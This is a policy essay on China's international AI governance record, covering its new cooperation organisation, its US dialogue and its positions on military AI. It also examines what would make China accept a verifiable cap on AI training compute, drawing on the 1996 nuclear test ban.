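| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | Nothing specific |
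| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel with the United States | Summit outcome | Nothing specific |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | Spoken understanding, reported by Washington | Autonomous military action |

### The action plan and the new organisation

A conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025. The plan calls AI "an international public good" that brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". Most of its 13 points are about spreading the technology, through shared data, computing infrastructure, open-source software and training for poorer countries. The point on safety asks governments to assess risks, build systems for testing AI and share information about threats. It does not ban developers from building anything or set conditions under which they would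 have to stop. A second plan, from July 2026, has similar priorities. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Anna Sytnik puts the number of founding states at 38 by August, none of them from the G7 or the European Union, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority", 2026), a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

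Sytnik also describes the treaty's terms. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Each member has one vote on its council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration, and there is no permanent, independent body of technical experts. Membership therefore commits China to taking part and paying annual dues. The organisation also plans to help coordinate technical standards, which could matter later, but its members do not include the United States, China's main rival in AI.

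China's legislature ratified the agreement in November 2026, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though this may only be the date of Russia's own decree. China ratified this treaty in about four months but has not ratified the test ban in thirty years, and the test ban required it to give up much more.

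Some governments may have to choose between the Chinese organisation and its rival, Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and the Chinese organisation a month later. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that members of both could lose their place in Pax Silica.

### Summits and UN resolutions

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, along with the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In February 2025 it signed the declaration of the Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

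In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in the UN General Assembly. In July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Both dealt with civilian AI, and they are only recommendations.

China has been more selective about military AI. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed "blueprint for action" that about 60 governments supported in Seoul in September 2024. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

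### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

The Seoul blueprint mentioned the importance of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China cannot have objected much to that part, because two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

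The promise is the most specific limit on AI that China has accepted from a rival, but it does not define human control or provide any way to check it. A government could use AI to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and still say that a person had made the decision. The promise probably required little change from China, since its leaders have always kept tight control over their nuclear weapons.

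China supports a ban in principle on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, but defines them so narrowly that a ban would affect very few. In a 2018 working paper for UN talks in Geneva, it said such a weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its mission, be impossible to switch off once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own would fall outside this definition if its operator could recall it. China also said that year that it wanted to ban using such weapons, but not developing them. In 2022 it proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It abstained on General Assembly resolutions about autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

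China publicly asked for the strictest rule on explosive yields in the test-ban talks, but it wants a much looser rule on autonomous weapons, and it has a military reason. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

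China continues to support international rules on military AI in general terms. In November 2026, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. According to El Balad, an Egyptian news site relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, the statement also called for continued talks on export controls. These talks matter to Beijing because the Dutch company ASML makes equipment for producing advanced chips.

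### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and President Trump agreed to hold the dialogue regularly.

China and the United States described their agreement in different terms, but the substance was much the same. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) called it a "China-U.S. AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and said the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. China's Foreign Ministry said only that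 it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would have to share.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they did so regularly, each would learn something about how the other judges dangerous systems.

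Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials that month or any exchange of testing methods, so the November round took place only if the presidents' conversation counts as one.

On the American side, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also made a narrower claim in the same interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The narrower version would let AI begin smaller operations without a human, and Bessent did not explain what counts as major. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding.

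Trump made the other claim on 20 November, when he said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

The Chinese account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi recommends that the two countries guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report that the presidents agreed on a rule for military operations. The 2024 nuclear statement was much narrower than the understanding Bessent described, but China confirmed it in writing.

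### What Beijing asks for

China has not publicly named a limit on AI that it would accept in exchange for concessions. But it has made several demands of other governments, some of which resemble its demands in the test-ban talks.

Beijing wants every country to have an equal right to develop AI. Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI and putting one country's security above others' in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, according to a summary in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets his remarks as a rebuke of American policy. China had defended peaceful nuclear explosions on similar grounds in the test-ban talks.

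China also asks for help for poorer countries and offers some itself. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). These governments also mattered to China in 1996, but many of them were then pressing it to stop nuclear testing. On AI they mostly want access to the technology, so China can win their support without limiting itself.

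China says the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, called the UN the "main channel". Two months earlier, China had founded its own AI organisation outside the UN system. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and spoke warmly of the project, so China can present the organisation as compatible with the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. Washington is unlikely to accept a UN forum with real powers, since Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation"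 of AI.

China's most important demand in practice is probably that the United States end its controls on chip exports. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run the most capable models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best chips and the equipment to make them. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department also limited Chinese companies' ability to rent such chips remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a threat of countermeasures and suggests that Xi's unusually warm welcome for Trump was meant to slow the dispute.

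The chip controls have no close parallel in the test-ban talks, because China's bomb programme did not depend on American suppliers. Beijing has much more reason to hold out over chips than it had over the satellite system it stopped demanding in 1996, because each year of restrictions affects what its companies can build. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in producing its own chips, though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

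### Binding rules at home

China regulates AI more strictly at home than its international record might suggest. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules on content, training data and users' personal information. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also submit a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

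These rules give the government considerable control over what the public sees, but they do little to limit a laboratory's research. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them.

China's strict domestic rules on AI don't show that it would accept international ones. The government can change its own regulations, decide when to enforce them and exempt the military. Under a treaty, it would have to answer to other states and perhaps let them check its compliance. China objected to test-ban inspections in 1996 even though it controlled its own laboratories.

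### Who in China wants limits?

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is one of the most prominent Chinese supporters of limits on advanced AI. In July 2025, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a Canadian pioneer of the field, joined other Chinese and Western experts in a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus. They warned that future systems might escape human control and asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines. That October, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

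Some Chinese institutions have worked on defining such red lines. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It proposes thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but developers are free to ignore it. International relations specialists have also called for limits on military uses of AI. After the Chinese–Dutch statement of November 2026, Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, said managing these risks was urgent because armed forces already use AI in their operations.

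Few prominent people in China publicly oppose all limits on AI. More often they argue for developing it faster. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AI as capable as humans was only a beginning and that the goal was superintelligence, which Yao and Zhang wanted to prohibit a month later. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has urged the government to give general AI the priority it once gave "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed a voluntary industry pledge in December 2024 to test their models and manage risks, but they did not promise to stop at any particular level of capability.

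Senior officials support both safety and speed. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a condition for speed, comparing AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. That August, the government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

Before the test ban, Chinese diplomats argued for a limit and many weapon scientists wanted more tests. On AI, several of China's most respected scientists want limits, while its largest technology companies are competing to build the systems those limits would cover. It is unclear from the scientists' public statements how much they influence the leadership. It is also unclear what the armed forces have advised, although any agreement on military AI would affect them most.

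## Under what conditions could China accept binding limits on AI?

Eight conditions made it easier for China to sign the test ban. It had secured the warheads it wanted, and its leaders saw only modest military value in more tests. The other nuclear powers accepted the same rule, and most developing countries supported it. China could help block inspections, it had a fixed date to prepare for, and it kept a way out. Its Foreign Ministry and some of its experts argued for signing. China has not said on what terms it would accept a binding limit on AI, so any answer is an inference from 1996 and from what Chinese officials say about AI now.

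A cap on the computing power used to train AI models makes a good test case because researchers have already drafted a treaty for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity.

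Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners could keep no more than 16 advanced chips together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and it could stay in force for decades. The drafters admit that neither government has the political will for it.

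### A capability already secured

If China signed in 1996 because it had finished its tests, the most important condition for a limit on AI is that China already has the capabilities it wants. Weapon designers could tell when their new warhead was ready, but AI development has no comparable end point. A limit would therefore have to wait until AI progress levelled off, or give China time to catch up before it took effect.

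Chinese developers have already trained models above the proposed cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But the draft would let everyone keep using existing models, and the best American models are stronger than the best Chinese ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. The draft would preserve that lead, much as the test ban preserved the advantage the United States had gained from a thousand tests.

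The gap in chips is much wider than seven months suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million, or about 5.5 percent, belong to China, although some chips of unknown ownership may also be Chinese. By comparison, China had carried out about 2 percent of the P5's nuclear tests when it stopped testing.

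China could still catch up under a cap on computing power if the treaty did not restrict research. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. After five more years at that rate, a training run at the cap could match one that takes 243 times as many operations today. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) therefore argues that a lasting halt must cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. China would probably find a cap without research limits easier to accept, but such a cap would do less to stop dangerous systems.

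A higher cap or a later starting date would give China's companies more time to catch up. But Washington would then have to accept in a treaty the progress it now uses chip controls to prevent.

### Modest value in continuing

Lewis's explanation of 1996 depends on Chinese leaders believing that a few warheads that could survive an attack were enough. There is no comparable evidence that they think a certain level of AI is enough. A less refined warhead can still deter an attack, but a weaker AI system may be little use against a stronger one in a cyberattack or a fast-moving battle. American leaders also talk as if only first place counts. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

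China's leaders might instead decide that more capable AI is too dangerous for anyone to build. They did not need to see China's own nuclear tests as a threat to the country to give up testing in 1996. A severe accident could change their view of AI quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly rapid cooperation, even between rivals.

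Chinese officials have shown some signs of concern about AI. Business Standard reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, though he may have been thinking more of domestic control than of a treaty. But the Foreign Ministry has publicly rejected arguments based on AI's dangers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow down. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, when asked about this, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

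### The same rule for rivals

If China signed the test ban for security, it needed the United States and Russia to accept the same limit. A training cap would suit China even better in one respect, because it would restrain the United States more than the test ban did. American laboratories had no plans for new nuclear tests in 1996, whereas American AI companies want to train ever larger models and have far more chips than Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

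Washington may therefore be harder to persuade than Beijing. The United States had already stopped testing when the test ban talks began, and it wanted a treaty. But The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

China would hardly see a cap as an equal rule if the United States could also decide how many chips Chinese companies may buy. Amodei's essay called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI, but also for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

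The two issues could be part of one bargain. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could check how buyers use exported chips, the United States might no longer need to ban sales to whole countries. China would then get something it wants in return for accepting checks. This seems the most promising exchange, though neither government has proposed it. In early December 2026, the US Congress was instead moving toward tighter restrictions. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills restricting Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package.

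China would presumably ask who else had to join, as it did about India in 1996. Scher and colleagues think a deal between only the two leading countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. But the more countries that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the more likely it is not to take effect, as has happened with the test ban.

### Support from developing countries

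If China signed the test ban to protect its standing, the views of developing countries matter most to whether it would accept limits on AI. These countries pressed China to stop nuclear testing, but many of them want more access to AI, so China could lose some of their goodwill by accepting a cap.

A cap that mainly served the two richest AI powers could also look unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Some of them warn that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen global inequality, a complaint critics also make about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To address this, several proposals offer other countries a share of the benefits. The draft treaty mentions access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

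The best forum for negotiating limits depends on why China signed in 1996. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China. That makes sense if China signed for security reasons, because those two governments have the most to offer each other. If China signed to protect its standing, a private negotiation would lack the audience that made refusal damaging. In that case, supporters of a cap would do better to win over Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa first and then bring a text to the General Assembly. They might also try the World AI Cooperation Organization, where China would find it awkward to oppose members it had recruited.

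### How inspectors could check a cap

Verification would begin with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones and make sure nobody used monitored chips for a forbidden run. New chips are easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. None of these companies is Chinese, so China might worry about depending on records from its rivals' suppliers. Those rivals, in turn, would want to see inside China's chip factories.

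Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it identified held only 15 percent of the total. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings.

A simple calculation shows why satellites would not be enough. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. The time needed to reach the cap is then:

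time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

With 16 chips, the most an owner could keep unmonitored, breaking the cap would take about five years. A hidden data centre with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect, could do it in 29 days, and one with 10,000 chips in about three days. The test ban has a similar weakness, because very small explosions are hard to detect.

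Inspectors would therefore need to enter data centres. They could count the chips, install cameras and compare the operator's records with the work the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The operator has to show that the chip-hours it can't explain are too few for a forbidden run.

On the same assumptions, a run at the cap takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its operator would have to account for more than 90 percent of them. With 100,000 chips, the share would be 99 percent. It would be higher still if a cheat could spread the run over several months.

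Power readings can show that chips are busy, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think a training run would be hard to recognise from power use alone if a government were trying to disguise it. A verifier could rerun part of the declared work to check that the results match, but only in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but it could not work efficiently with other groups on a large training run.

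Devices attached to the network could record what passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such device, but so far only as a schematic design. Inspectors can also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as a method new to export control that existing technology could support.

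| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Someone is running a secret project | Needs little preparation, but results are uncertain |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Possible with existing technology, but owners might tamper with chips |
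| Power readings | How hard the chips are working | Weak evidence of what they are doing |
| Limits on data flow between chips | Groups of chips can't easily train a large model together | Probably needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Rerunning declared work | The operator's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Network devices | The chips did only the declared work | Still at the design stage |

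Research supports simple inspections more than the technical devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as "currently deployable", but says they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the strictest audits, which include surprise visits, destructive hardware tests and monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they studied need years of development. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip and sensor checks until researchers make substantial progress.

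Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would take an enormous risk, so other governments would probably trust these methods less in China than in more open countries.

### Why China would fear spying again

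The training cap would put inspectors in Chinese data centres from the start, without anyone having to accuse China of a violation or vote to approve an inspection. So China could not protect itself as it did in 1996, by making inspections harder to approve.

The inspectors would also be closer to valuable secrets. A data centre may hold companies' code, users' personal information and military work. It also holds the weights of AI models, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have most of what they needed to run it. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal.

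China has already objected to chip functions that treaty inspectors might find useful, because its cyberspace regulator saw them as a means of foreign control. In July 2025 the regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the complaint to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips.

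American companies are now using location checks more widely. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes such export checks as a chance to test methods for later international agreements. The checks may work as a technical trial but still be poor preparation for diplomacy, because China would first encounter the technology as a way to enforce American restrictions against it.

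China would probably prefer checks that reveal little. Checking limits on data flow requires access to the building but not to the code. Engineers from both countries could examine a network device together before anyone installed it. Even so, Chinese security officials would have to allow equipment that foreigners had helped to design into important data centres.

### A deadline and a way out

The 1996 deadline helped China's weapon scientists plan their last tests and made China's promise hard to back out of. No government has named a year for a binding limit on AI.

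Setting a date would also carry a risk, because AI companies would have a strong reason to train their largest models before the cap took effect, much as China hurried its last tests. That rush gave China a better warhead, but a rush in AI could produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent. Negotiators could reduce the danger by agreeing on a temporary cap at the start of the talks, although China might refuse one before it knew the final terms.

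Finke sees a similar problem at the end of a treaty, because developers who expect a limit to expire will prepare to expand as soon as it does. Finke still recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the cap in steps. Governments could also withdraw if extraordinary events occurred, as they can from the test ban.

Finke would require four months' notice of withdrawal, two months less than the test ban does. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, which took about four months, and is meant to give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty starts building.

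An easy exit would make the treaty more acceptable to China, especially if its leaders still want, as Lewis believes they did in 1996, to be sure they can defend themselves. But it would worry other countries more than the test ban's exit clause does. A country that leaves the test ban must prepare a test site before it can explode anything, whereas one that leaves a training cap already has the chips and could exceed the limit in three days with 10,000 of them. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger, but their proposal lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

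China might also sign an AI treaty and leave it unratified, as it did with the test ban. Other countries would then have a promise about training runs without the inspections needed to check it. Satellites and seismic stations provide some evidence about nuclear tests whether or not the test ban is in force, but without access to data centres, other countries would largely have to trust China to keep to a cap on training runs.

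### A ministry and experts in favour

The Foreign Ministry, which argued for the test ban, now criticises calls to slow AI down. Some respected Chinese scientists want limits, but the technology companies would lose business and, unlike the weapon scientists in 1996, have not finished their main work. If the ministry won in 1996 only because the top leaders were already inclined to stop testing, scientists' support for limits on AI will not be enough unless the top leaders make a similar decision.

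Experts could still do preparatory work for an agreement. American and Chinese physicists discussed a test ban in Beijing months before China publicly promised one. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should take on a similar role, because diplomats don't yet have the technical tools for an agreement. They think it may be too early for arms control on AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which make each side's conduct easier to understand without limiting it. Regular exchanges between the United States and China about testing methods would be one such measure.

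### A narrower limit would be easier

A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons meets more of the conditions than a training cap does.

| Condition | Cap on training runs | Ban on AI launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| Capability secured | No clear finishing point | China can already deter an attack without it |
| Value in continuing | High, for the military and for business | Low, since leaders want to keep control |
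| Same rule for rivals | Equal on paper, but the United States keeps stronger models | Equal |
| Developing countries | Many want more access to AI | Little reason to object |
| Inspections | Constant access to data centres | Access to command systems, which nobody would grant |
| Deadline | Could cause a rush | Could begin at once |
| Way out | Quick, because the chips remain | Quick and hard for others to notice |
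| Ministry and experts | Divided | Xi has already endorsed the principle |

A ban on letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons would be almost impossible to verify, but this matters less because each government has its own reasons to comply. A leader who let a machine decide would give up personal control over the most serious decision a state can make.

A narrow ban would also have little effect, because it would not prevent AI from influencing launch decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme that uses AI to help commanders make sense of battlefield information and aims to include nuclear command and communications. AI could shape what a president sees without having authority to launch. Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

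China has accepted limits of this kind before, in the treaties on outer space and the seabed. Turning the 2024 statement on nuclear launch into a treaty would be worthwhile, but it would not show that China was ready to accept a cap on AI training.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics say AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for nuclear treaties to teach us much about limiting it. Their main arguments, which Hatz collects, are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly, that private companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Fujimoto and Benz repeat some of these points from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, and add that slow negotiations could fall behind the technology.

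The comparison with 1996 is particularly weak on commerce. China lost no export industry when it stopped testing, and it could expect better relations with its trading partners. A training cap would deprive Chinese companies of future products and perhaps whole markets. Economic development was one of China's reasons for signing the test ban, but it is now mostly a reason to oppose a limit on AI.

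AI development also has no single observable event like an explosion. A nuclear test sends a shock wave through the ground, and nobody conducts one by accident during ordinary work. A forbidden training run uses the same buildings, chips and electricity as permitted work, and afterward the developer can copy the trained model and move it elsewhere.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts for describing competition between rivals and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also show what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it thought the plan would cement American dominance. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China made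 the same complaint about the test ban but signed anyway, so rivals may still sign an unequal agreement.

Others defend the comparison when it comes to verification. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison because nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile great powers learning to verify each other's promises. But they admit that inspectors have no measurement that can identify a harmful AI system the way radiation readings can tell some missiles apart.

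These replies justify using nuclear history for ideas and warnings. Using it to predict what China would accept is harder, because China's motives would have to be similar now, and even its motives in 1996 are disputed. China's decision to sign the test ban did not depend on a new fear of nuclear weapons, so the common objection that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger has less force here. China signed when further tests were worth less to it than a treaty that also bound its rivals. It has not reached that point with AI, and a training cap would have to offer it more than the test ban did.
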